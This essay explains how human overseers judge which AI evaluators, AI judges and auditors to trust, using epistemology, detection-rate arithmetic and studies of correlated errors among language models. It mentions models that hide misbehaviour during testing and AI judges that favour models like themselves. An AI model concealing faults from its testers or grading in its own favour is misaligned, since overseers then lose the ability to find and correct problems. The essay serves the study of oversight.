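# How human overseers decide which AI evaluator, model or auditor to trust on a given question

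## The problem of choosing a source you cannot check

Companies that develop large AI models test them before release, and overseers then have to decide what the results mean. Overseers are people who must make decisions about an AI system and rely on other people's findings to do so. They include developers' safety staff, regulators, board members and researchers. Most of them cannot check for themselves the facts their decisions depend on, so much of their job is choosing whom or what to believe.

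An overseer might be the head of safety at an AI company, who must decide whether a new model may go on sale. She needs to know whether the model could give real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon, whether it can work for days at a time without supervision, and whether it misbehaves in ways that stay hidden during testing.

She also has several sources, a source being anything she might rely on for an answer. Her company's test team has written a report, and so has an outside evaluator, an organisation that tests AI systems and reports what they can do or tend to do. An auditor, an outside party that checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard, has reviewed the company's safety procedures. Her other sources are AI systems. An AI judge, a language model that grades the output of other models, has marked thousands of the new model's answers. An AI auditor,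 an AI agent that investigates another model for hidden faults, has produced a list of suspected faults. The sources disagree on the third question, where the test team found nothing and the AI auditor reported a possible fault.

An overseer would have trouble checking the answers herself, partly for a reason that applies to everyone. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig observed that people believe far more than they could ever check, because much of the evidence can be understood only after long training and life is short. To check an answer about a virology protocol, for example, the overseer would have to know enough virology to tell a dangerous protocol from one that only looks dangerous.

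But even a trained overseer could not settle the matter by reading the reports carefully. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of how the New York courts regulate legal AI tools, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A reader can catch an error of commission, such as an invented case citation, by looking it up. But the only way to find an error of omission, such as a precedent missing from a legal brief, is to do the research again. A report that a model has no dangerous fault is exposed mainly to errors of omission. If the testers missed a fault, their report would read the same as if there had been none. The overseer would have to repeat the tests to find out, and if she could do that she would hardly need the source.

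People already face this problem with doctors, lawyers and financial auditors, whom most clients trust without following their reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) gives these examples and treats authority as relative, so a source has to be better placed than the person who consults it but need not meet any absolute standard. An AI judge with many flaws could still be better placed than the overseer on some questions. The overseer has to find out which sources are better placed than she is, and on which questions.

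### The novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this problem its standard form in *Experts* (2001). A novice faces two people who claim expertise and contradict each other. She has no opinions about the field, or none she trusts enough to use, and she cannot become an expert before she has to decide. Goldman asks whether she can have good reason to believe one over the other. Hardwig had called a layperson's reliance on an expert blind. Goldman replied that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have her own reasons for thinking that the expert's are good. He listed five kinds of evidence that might give her such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

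Experts' arguments give a novice only limited help in deciding whom to trust. Much of what an expert says is "esoteric" in Goldman's sense, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true. Usually the novice cannot tell how well it supports the conclusion either, but can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every point her rival makes, and the rival never answers hers, that is some evidence that she knows more. Goldman gives this limited weight, and gives quickness and polish even less, because a well-coached witness can have both. The same caution applies to language models, which can produce a smooth rebuttal to almost anything. The forum post *Argument Screens Off Authority* describes the opposite extreme, in which a listener understands an argument so completely that the speaker's credentials hardly matter. That requires the technical ability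 to follow the argument, which the overseer lacks in virology.

Counting heads looks safer. Suppose four evaluators think the model safe and one does not. Goldman's doubt about siding with the four starts from a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, and yet ten thousand of them add nothing to his opinion. The proof uses Bayes' rule, by which evidence should move a belief according to how much likelier that evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Say that expert X believes some hypothesis H, and that expert Y then turns out to believe it too. What Y adds to X is this ratio:

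P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as that percentage does not depend on whether H is true. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. For Y's agreement to count as evidence, Y must have some chance of avoiding X's mistake, either by investigating separately, for example with an experiment, or by critically examining X's reasons. A small group of experts who think for themselves can therefore outweigh a larger group who do not.

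The main reply is David Coady's *When experts disagree* (2007). Coady grants that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but he rejects the general principle that a dependent opinion adds nothing, and holds that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey made a related objection in 2013, which Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains with a logic exam in which Chad copies his answer from Beth. If Chad looked the answer over first, his agreement is some evidence that it is right, because he might have caught a mistake. If he only checked that Beth is good at logic, his copying is still evidence that someone vetted her. If he copied her blindly, his agreement adds nothing, but Lackey's explanation is that blind copying is irrational, so Chad was never Beth's equal as a thinker.

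Barnett thinks that a principle of dependence still holds, in the right form. His test is whether anyone could have predicted the agreement. Chad reads carefully and might have reached a different answer, so his agreement counts, but it would not if he had been certain to agree. If the novice already knows that Chad vetted Beth, the vetting is her evidence and Chad's copying adds nothing to it. The test also applies when nobody copies. Suppose millions of strangers tell the sex of a chicken by the same rule of thumb, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody ever misapplies. Shown one chicken, they all give the same verdict, so all their verdicts together are worth no more as evidence than one.

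Barnett's argument seems stronger for an overseer's purposes. Evaluators can fail together without copying each other if they run the same public test, or if the AI judge and the AI auditor share one underlying model. Coady's defence still holds in part, because an overseer seldom knows that two sources were bound to agree, so a second opinion will usually be worth something. Its value depends on how likely it was to differ from the first if the first was wrong.

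Credentials also depend on agreement. In Goldman's view, a certifying body passes people who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that it regards as basic, so a certificate shows that its holder agrees with the certifier. This often works well enough. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of why people do and do not rely on machines, cites the finding that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, whatever the particular engineer's ability. But the field must have real expertise to certify. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes's attack on the mental health profession, which had plenty of credentials but, according to Dawes, very doubtful expertise. Similarly, a credential in AI testing could show that its holder knows the accepted methods without showing that those methods find faults.

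An outsider can often learn about a source's interests more easily. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who compared studies of new cancer drugs in 1999. They found that 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. This difference is a good reason to discount a favourable study that a company paid for. It does not show which studies were wrong, since the companies may also have picked more promising drugs, and it does not help against a bias shared by a whole field. Goldman considers field-wide bias more serious, partly because novices have such trouble seeing it.

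Goldman puts most hope in track records, although a novice who cannot judge answers in a field seems unable to mark an expert's past answers either. His solution is that she may be able to check an answer later that she cannot check now. In 2000, ordinary people could not say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. An expert who repeatedly gets such questions right, where a guess would nearly always fail, must know something that the novice does not. The novice can then also place some trust in the people whom this expert trained or recommends.

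Some of the overseer's three questions are harder to check than others. If an evaluator predicts that the model can finish a week's programming job alone, she can set the job and look at the result. Waiting for someone to build a biological weapon is not an acceptable way to check a prediction about that risk. And if a fault stays concealed, she never sees an outcome, so an auditor who missed it has the same record as an auditor who had nothing to find. In that case she lacks ground truth, which is the correct answer, known independently of the source she is checking. Researchers can create ground truth by deliberately planting faults in a model, which lets them measure an auditor's detection rate, the share of real faults of a given kind that a source finds.

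### Competence, access and independence

Goldman compares his novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but she can ask how good each witness's eyesight is and whether the witness was there. Good eyesight doesn't help if the witness was elsewhere. Similarly, an overseer can ask whether a source is competent to answer this sort of question and whether it has access to whatever the answer depends on, such as the model with its safeguards switched off or the records of its training. She can also ask whether the source is independent, or whether money, control or shared errors tie its answer to the party or model it assesses.

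A source can easily have two of competence, access and independence but lack the third. On biological weapons, the company's own team may have excellent biologists and full access to the model, but it isn't independent because the company wants to sell the model. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a proposal for building AI judges out of experts' reasoning, assumes that companies cannot credibly evaluate their own models. It adds that regulators can order an evaluation but rarely have the expertise to design one, so a regulator with the legal power to demand the model would have access and independence but not competence. A group of university virologists would be competent and independent. But if they can test only the public version and it refuses most of the relevant requests, they will learn how well the refusals work but little about what the model could do without them.

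An overseer should discount reassurance from an in-house team because the team isn't independent, but she has good reason to listen if it reports a danger, since doing so goes against its employer's interest. A source can also lack independence for reasons other than money. An AI judge that learned from much the same data as the model it grades may overlook the same mistakes.

A source's competence and access both change from one question to the next. Its jurisdiction is the set of questions on which it has both shown competence and the access needed to answer. An evaluator with a strong record on long programming jobs has no jurisdiction over virology until it shows some skill there, however good its reputation. Institutions find it hard to keep these limits in mind. The New York courts have a technology division that controls which AI tools judges and staff may use, and Williams points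 out that its approval establishes only that a product is technologically safe, not whether it suits a particular legal task.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and an overseer relies on a source when she acts on its answer. Trust usually guides reliance, but a person can have one without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of people who take advice from AI systems, describes the reverse case, in which a person has little trust in a system but has to rely on it anyway. An overseer with a release date to meet and only one evaluator is in a similar position.

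People can err by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene for 24 hours while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course, and it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected their automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

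Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how often the source is right on the kind of question being asked. This definition combines two ideas that Lee and See keep separate: "calibration", the match between a person's trust and what a machine can do, and "functional specificity", trust that attaches to particular functions rather than the whole machine. An overseer needs both, since she could judge an evaluator accurately in general and still not know that it is very unreliable on one of her three questions. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports a further condition from the same line of research, that trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. An overseer who trusts a good evaluator because its reports look professional does not meet this condition.

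This makes calibration hard to measure. Researchers often count how frequently people follow a system's advice, but Raees and Papangelis object that someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well without ever telling good advice from bad. Experiments are needed to learn how people choose among advisers, though how much a given report should change their minds can partly be calculated.

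### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that, before any audit, the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a certain kind of fault. An auditor then examines the model and reports no fault. This auditor detects the fault in 70% of models that have it and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models.

Among 1,000 such models, 200 have the fault, and the auditor catches 140 of them and misses 60. Of the 800 sound models, it wrongly flags 80 and clears 720. So 780 models receive a clean report, and 60 of those, or 7.7%, have the fault. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a model has the fault from 20% to about 8%.

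If the same auditor looks for a kind of fault that it finds only 20% of the time, and everything else stays the same, it misses 160 of the 200 faulty models. Of its 880 clean reports, 160 are now on faulty models, so the chance of a fault after a clean report is about 18%. The report may be worded identically and the auditor may be just as careful, but the overseer has learned little, because the chance was 20% before the audit. At a detection rate of 10%, she would learn nothing from a clean report, because the auditor would clear faulty models as often as sound ones.

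An auditor that is poor at finding some kind of fault can still change the overseer's estimate a good deal by reporting one, even though its clean report changes her estimate by only two points. With the 70% detection rate, 140 of the auditor's 220 alarms are real, or 64%. With the 20% rate, 40 of 120 are real, or 33%.

The arithmetic also applies to the dispute about dependent experts. If a second auditor with the same rates as the 70% auditor also clears the model, the chance of a fault depends on how the two auditors' errors are related. If their errors are independent, 18 faulty models and 648 sound ones pass both audits, and the chance of a fault drops to 2.7%. If the second auditor runs the same tests and always gets the same result, the chance stays at 7.7%. An auditor similar to Barnett's careful copier falls between these cases. Checking the first auditor's work, finding half of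 the faults it missed and raising no new false alarms would bring the chance to 4%.

All these figures assume that the overseer knows the detection rate, which is the number she is least likely to have. Williams found that the New York courts have the same problem with legal AI. In their own documents, the courts ask for error rates that nobody has measured. In place of that evidence they prescribe training, checklists and careful review, all of which a lawyer can complete without learning how often the tool fails.

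A single overall score, the share of all questions that a source gets right, can hide information an overseer needs when choosing a source. The table shows this with invented results for two sources on 100 questions whose answers the overseer later learned.

| Type of question | Questions | Source A right | Source B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | 60 | 57 (95%) | 45 (75%) |
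| Long unsupervised work | 30 | 28 (93%) | 22 (73%) |
| Concealed misbehaviour | 10 | 3 (30%) | 8 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 88 (88%) | 75 (75%) |

Source A is 13 points better overall but much worse on concealed misbehaviour, which barely affects its total because only ten of the 100 questions were of that type. If the overseer must use one source for everything, and her questions come in these proportions, she should take A. If she can choose question by question, she can use A for the first two types and B for the third, which would have given her 93 right answers out of 100. Ten questions are not much evidence, though, and some of the gap between A's three right answers and B's eight could be luck.

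Even within one type of question, accuracy can mislead. When 20% of models have a fault, an auditor who clears every model without looking is right 80% of the time. An auditor who detects 20% of faults and raises false alarms on 10% of sound models is right only 76% of the time. The first auditor is more accurate, but its reports give no information about which models are faulty. To judge how informative a report is, the overseer needs the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, for the kind of fault she is asking about.

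## Experiments on choosing among advisers

An overseer who doesn't know a source's detection rate has to judge it by what she has noticed, and one of the easiest things to notice is whether it agrees with her. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, tested how much agreement affects people's choice of adviser. They ran nine online experiments at the University of Oxford, with 360 people in the final analysis. Each participant got to know two computer-generated advisers and then chose, question by question, which to hear from.

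In every experiment, participants answered a question, received advice and then gave a final answer. Some did a dots task, in which two boxes of dots appeared for 300 milliseconds and they said which held more. The program kept adjusting the difficulty so that people were right about 71% of the time on their own. In this task, they answered 60 questions with each adviser before they could choose between them. Others did a dates task, in which they said whether a 20th-century event, such as the first four-minute mile, came before or after a given year. This task was harder (people were right 59% of the time) and much shorter, with 15 questions per adviser. When the choice was between an accurate adviser and an agreeing one, participants in the dates task marked the event's year on a timeline instead.

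Some of the dates groups, but none of the dots groups, got feedback: they were told the right answer after each question while they were getting to know the advisers. The table gives the share of choices that went to the adviser named first, so 50% means no preference. The effect size, Cohen's d, is how far the average share is from 50%, divided by the standard deviation across participants. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

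| Advisers on offer | Task | Feedback | People | Chose the first | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | Dots | No | 50 | 57% | 0.44 |
| | Dates | No | 28 | 45% | −0.18 |
| | Dates | Yes | 34 | 67% | 0.58 |
| More agreeing or less agreeing | Dots | No | 50 | 61% | 0.77 |
| | Dates | No | 35 | 63% | 0.44 |
| | Dates | Yes | 39 | 52% | 0.07 |
| Agreeing or accurate | Dots | No | 64 | 46% | −0.13 |
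| | Dates | No | 29 | 51% | 0.03 |
| | Dates | Yes | 31 | 17% | −1.37 |

With feedback, people strongly favoured accurate advisers. When one adviser was accurate and the other merely tended to agree with them, they chose the accurate one 83% of the time, the largest effect in the series. Without feedback, they leaned towards whichever adviser had agreed with them more.

Jaquiery and Yeung had also expected people who got no feedback to choose the agreeing adviser more often than the accurate one, but on average people chose the two about equally often. Individuals varied widely, with some always choosing the accurate adviser and others always choosing the agreeing one. These opposed preferences may have cancelled out, or people may have grown suspicious of an adviser who agreed with them even when they were guessing.

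There is stronger evidence that feedback leads people to prefer accurate advisers than that it stops them preferring advisers who agree with them. On the dates task, feedback raised the share choosing the more accurate adviser from 45% to 67%, a statistically reliable difference. The share choosing the more agreeing adviser fell from 63% to 52%, but that drop could be due to chance.

Choosing the worse adviser meant less accurate answers. On the timeline task, people's first guesses missed by about 16 years on average. While they were getting to know the advisers, advice from the accurate one reduced the error by 9.7 years, and advice from the agreeing one reduced it by 1.5 years.

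### Why agreement can stand in for accuracy

A preference for agreement looks like vanity, but there is a decent argument for it. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the overseer is right with probability p and the adviser with probability a, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

If participants answer two-option questions correctly with probability p, and their errors are independent of the adviser's, each extra percentage point of adviser accuracy adds 2p − 1 percentage points of agreement. On the dots task p was 0.71, so each point of accuracy added 0.42 points of agreement. An adviser who was right 80% of the time agreed with participants on 62.6% of questions, and one who was right 60% of the time agreed on 54.2%. A person whose own judgement is better than chance can therefore learn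 something about an adviser's accuracy from how often they agree, without seeing the correct answers.

She learns it slowly, though, because a 20-point gap in accuracy produces a gap of only about 8 points in agreement, or five extra agreements in 60 questions. On the dates task, where p was only 0.59, a 21-point gap in accuracy produced a gap of less than 4 points in agreement. That is about half an extra agreement in 15 questions, so it's not surprising that people could not pick out the better adviser without feedback.

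An overseer can judge sources better by giving more weight to whether they agree with her on questions where she is confident. If she is right on 90% of those questions, a 20-point gap in accuracy between two sources produces a 16-point gap in how often they agree with her. But she then learns about a source's accuracy on questions she could have answered without it, and the source may be less accurate on the others.

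If the overseer does no better than a coin toss, 2p − 1 is zero and agreement carries no information about the adviser. If she holds a common misconception and is usually wrong, a better adviser will agree with her less often than a worse one, and she will gradually come to trust the worse one more.

The formula also fails if the adviser's answer depends on the overseer's. In the dots experiment, the agreeing adviser endorsed the participant's answer 80% of the time, whether that answer was right or wrong. It was right on only 62.6% of questions, while the accurate adviser was right on 80% and agreed on 62.6%. Judging the two by agreement would have ranked the less accurate adviser higher. A consultant who tells clients what they hope to hear can produce the same pattern. An evaluator with no intent to please can also produce it, by learning the field from the same papers as the overseer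 and making the same mistakes.

### Panels of AI advisers

An overseer with several sources can also check whether they agree. Earlier second-opinion studies examined how extra advice changes people's reliance on a first AI recommendation, but not the pressure a group can exert. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied that pressure with 348 crowd workers on a Japanese platform.

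Participants made yes-or-no predictions about 50 people from real datasets. Depending on their group, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. Each participant made a first prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final prediction. The AIs were decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, and a language model wrote out their reasons in plain sentences. Every tree was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%), while people alone averaged 64%.

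Accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks, rising from an average of 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task and from a median of 64% to 68% on the dating task. Panel size had no reliable effect on accuracy in the recidivism task. Five advisers were not reliably better than one on any task.

How much people relied on the advisers depended heavily on whether the advisers agreed, and little on how many there were. The next table covers the three-adviser panels and the cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the panel's majority.

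| Task | Switched when the panel was right: unanimous | Same, split 2–1 | Kept own answer when the panel was wrong: unanimous | Same, split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Recidivism | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A unanimous panel made people much more likely to accept a correction, but also much more likely to give up a right answer. Participants had no way to tell a right panel from a wrong one, so following unanimous advice led to both results. Following it was still fairly sensible here, since final accuracy was higher than initial accuracy on the recidivism and dating tasks and no lower on the income task, where initial accuracy was already high.

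When one of the five advisers disagreed with the rest, the panel influenced people less in the recidivism and dating tasks, but people still improved on their first answers in all three tasks. When the panel split three to two, people did not improve in any task and became less confident.

Tsuchiya and Baba think people switched both because they felt social pressure and because they treated agreement as evidence, but their case for pressure is weak. Participants who saw several AIs rated the pressure they felt between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers also checked whether people who felt more pressure, or who thought the AI was more intelligent, switched more often. Three of the 18 correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

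A second study gave panels of three advisers human faces, names and a chatty tone. These features did not reliably affect accuracy or how much people relied on the advice in any task, although people found the advice more useful on the dating task and felt more in charge of their decisions on the income task.

### What a majority is worth

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the disappointing result for five advisers to the confusion that a three-to-two split causes. Part of the reason may also be that going from three advisers to five raises the majority's accuracy only slightly, even if their errors are independent. If each adviser is right 70% of the time on two-answer questions, the majority of three is right 78.4% of the time. With five advisers, the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or 30.9%, the chance for exactly four is 36.0%, and the chance for all five is 16.8%.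 The majority of five is therefore right 83.7% of the time, a gain of about 5 points.

The ideal case is also unlikely. If the five advisers share every error, their majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one adviser alone. This illustrates Goldman's point about experts who are not independent. The decision trees in the panel experiment were all trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors.

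The table also includes an intermediate case where the five give one shared answer to a random half of the questions and answer the rest independently.

| Errors of the five advisers | Majority right | All five agree | Right when all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 84% | 17% of questions | 99% |
| One shared answer on half of the questions | 77% | 59% | 74% |
| One shared answer on every question | 70% | 100% | 70% |

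The last column matters most to an overseer. Sharing half of their answers costs the majority 7 points, but it costs a unanimous verdict 25. An overseer who thought her five evaluators independent would treat their agreement as near certainty when about one unanimous verdict in four was wrong. (Real panels also tend to be unanimous on easy questions. The calculation leaves this out, so it probably makes unanimity look somewhat worse than it is.)

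### How far language models share their errors

The table's row for independent sources is a poor guide when the sources are language models, because their errors tend to be correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models from two public leaderboards on questions that both models got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

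Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. But two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between them. An overseer who picked that pair for diversity would have received nearly the same opinion from both.

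The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem a little. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even two people who had never met would choose the same wrong one more often than chance predicts. But that doesn't explain why more accurate models made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure, and also finds that AI judges favour models like themselves. Agreement among the most accurate models, which an overseer has most reason to consult, therefore adds the least evidence.

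Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned the correlation into a number of votes. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair they had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had said. Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics, in which k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges:

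effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With φ at 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding judges of the same kind doesn't help much, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 ÷ φ, which is about 2.6 here. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, whereas Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, far from the near certainty that nine independent votes would give. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between real and independent panels, even with access to the correct answers.

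The best single judge scored 71.8% on the same items, almost the same as the panel's 72.0%, and it beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two other datasets. But Kohli needed the correct answers to identify the best judge, so these results don't show that overseers should drop panels and use the best model. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first dataset, so an overseer who couldn't tell them apart would have done better with the panel than with a judge picked at random.

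Human annotators looked much more independent than the models. Kohli's figures were 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 effective votes for the humans on the three datasets, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison favors the humans, because the human majority supplied the correct answers. A mistake that most people made counted as correct, so only individual slips could count as errors, and those tend to be independent. The difference still gives an overseer some reason to add a human expert to a panel of nine models rather than a tenth model.

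*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports an even lower figure, the equivalent of about 1.6 independent evaluations from five models classifying software packages. That calculation counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so five perfect models would score as a single evaluation because they would always agree. The 1.6 is therefore a less useful measure of shared errors than Kohli's 2.2.

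An overseer is more likely to get a useful second opinion from a source that uses a different method, such as a laboratory test instead of a written quiz, than from another model reading the same material.

### Telling people how good the adviser is

Feedback taught the Oxford participants which adviser was accurate. Simply telling people would be quicker, and Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tried that in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, with 545 Americans and a lie-detection task. Participants read five transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. They guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could switch to it.

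The guesses came from GPT-4, which was right on 56% of the full set of transcripts. The researchers chose which five transcripts to show so that each adviser was right on one, two or three of them (20%, 40% or 60%). Only half of the participants learned their adviser's score before deciding whether to switch. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and people on their own were right 35% of the time.

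| AI adviser's accuracy | Switched, score hidden | Switched, score shown | Change in accuracy, score hidden | Change in accuracy, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 | +2 |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 | +10 |

Only the 5-point loss and the two 10-point gains in accuracy were statistically reliable. People who didn't know the score switched about equally often however good the adviser was. They expected an AI to get about three in five questions right, so their trust happened to suit the best adviser and was too high for the other two. Disclosing the score made people more cautious with the two weaker advisers and had no effect with the best one.

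The evidence that disclosure steered people away from the worst adviser is weaker than it looks. The informed and uninformed groups ended at almost the same level, 25% and 26%. The uninformed group had started higher by chance, so it had more room to fall. Switching dropped from 22% to 14%, which is stronger evidence that people used the information.

They also used it much less than they should have. Always taking the best adviser's answer would have scored 60%, but the informed group scored 46%. These participants were about 60% confident in their own guesses on average, although only about 37% of the guesses were right. That confidence gave them little reason to defer to an adviser that was right 60% of the time. To use a source's score well, an overseer also needs a realistic idea of her own accuracy, and she probably gets even less feedback on her own judgement than on her sources.

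Without a published score, people have to infer a model's quality from its answers, which can mislead them. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, scored 15 models' written answers to legal questions separately for relevance and factual correctness. Models that scored higher on relevance tended to score lower on correctness (a rank correlation of −0.46).

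### Experts who consult an AI

Overseers often see an AI's work only through a report from a human expert who used it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects trust, using a simulated session with an academic adviser. Each of the 157 participants played a student who needed a valid course schedule but had no way to check whether a schedule was valid.

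The adviser at first missed an invalid course in some sessions and made no mistake in others. The adviser worked alone, called on an AI to check the schedule, or had an AI that monitored the conversation and flagged problems automatically. Every session ended with a valid schedule because the adviser or the AI caught each mistake.

Participants who had seen a mistake trusted the adviser less, rated the adviser's expertise, integrity and goodwill lower, and were less willing to return. Neither the presence of an AI nor the way it was involved made a significant difference to these responses. Participants also placed no extra trust in the AI for catching the mistake. Further statistical tests favoured no effect of the type of AI involvement over an effect, by factors of about 4 to 7. However, the study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and the AI never made an error, so participants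 could not compare a good AI with a bad one.

Trusting an adviser less after a mistake is reasonable, because the mistake is evidence about competence. But the overseer relies on the final report, which depends on the whole process, including the checks. If overseers react as these participants did, an evaluator that lists the errors its checks caught will look worse than one that has no checks and nothing to list. The first may well be safer to rely on, and penalizing it gives evaluators a reason not to disclose the errors they catch.

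### From crowd workers to professional overseers

None of these experiments recruited people who oversee AI systems. The participants were mostly paid online volunteers who spent 15 minutes to an hour on questions that had no consequences for them, so the findings about human choice should be applied to overseers with caution. The arithmetic of majorities and the measurements of shared error among models still apply, because they don't depend on who reads the answers.

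Feedback would probably affect professionals in the same direction, since it would be odd if they could see which source was right and ignored it. But overseers can seldom see this, especially when faults are concealed, so they are in the same position as the participants who got no feedback. They also have fewer chances to learn. The dots group saw 60 answers from each adviser within an hour. An overseer who reads four reports a year from an evaluator would need 15 years to see as many, and by then the evaluator's methods and the models would have changed several times.

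An overseer can ask an evaluator for its reasons, look into who pays it, or order a further test, while the participants in these experiments had only the advice itself. Her training should also make her judgement better than theirs, so an evaluator's agreement with her is a stronger sign that it is right. But the same training makes shared error more likely. Specialists in AI safety read the same papers and use the same tests, so two of them may agree because both have absorbed the field's current mistakes. Which effect is larger probably varies by question, and these experiments can't show which is larger in a given case.

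Higher stakes could change behaviour too. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues chose academic advice partly because its stakes are moderate, and they make no claim about how strong the effect would be in medicine or law. Tsuchiya and Baba reminded participants in the recidivism task that such predictions matter in real courts, and those participants stuck to their own answers more than the income group did. This hints that overseers might resist AI advice, including good advice, on high-stakes questions, although the participants' answers did not affect any real defendants.

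The disclosure experiment differs from an overseer's situation in a more basic way, because its participants learned how often the AI was right on the same five transcripts they had in front of them. An overseer can only get scores from other questions, which somebody has already marked, and has to work out whether those scores are a guide to the question she is asking now.

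## Predicting where a model will be right from its past answers and scores

An overseer who has seen a model answer some questions has to guess which others it can answer, and she uses those guesses to decide what to use it for. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) named the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function. It takes one question and the model's answer to it, and returns a person's new estimate of the chance that the model will get another question right.

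The function matters because people choose which questions a model gets. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, puts the same questions to every model. In ordinary use, people give a model the questions they expect it to get right, and those differ from one model to the next. Vafa and colleagues write the two kinds of performance like this:

benchmark performance = Σ p(x) t(x)

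performance in use = Σ h(x | f) t(x)

Here t(x) is 1 if model f answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) is the fixed weight of question x in the benchmark, and h(x | f) is the weight of question x among the questions people give to model f.

A more capable model can give more wrong answers if its users misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who works out the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets only right answers. The same user may decide that the second model is good at mathematics in general and ask it questions in all three subjects. If the questions are split equally among the subjects, a third of the answers will be wrong.

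### What people infer from one answer

To measure the function, Vafa and colleagues surveyed people on Prolific, an online research platform. Each respondent read a question and estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer it correctly. The respondent then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. Any change reflected what the respondent inferred from that one answer. The 16,347 questions came from 57 tasks in MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional subjects, and 22 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection designed to be difficult for language models.

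In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimates. This makes sense, since an answer about a sitcom is no guide to whether a model can do arithmetic. The researchers therefore collected the main data in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and they used more of those pairs in the next stage. The final 18,972 examples include far more pairs that prompt an inference than a random sample would.

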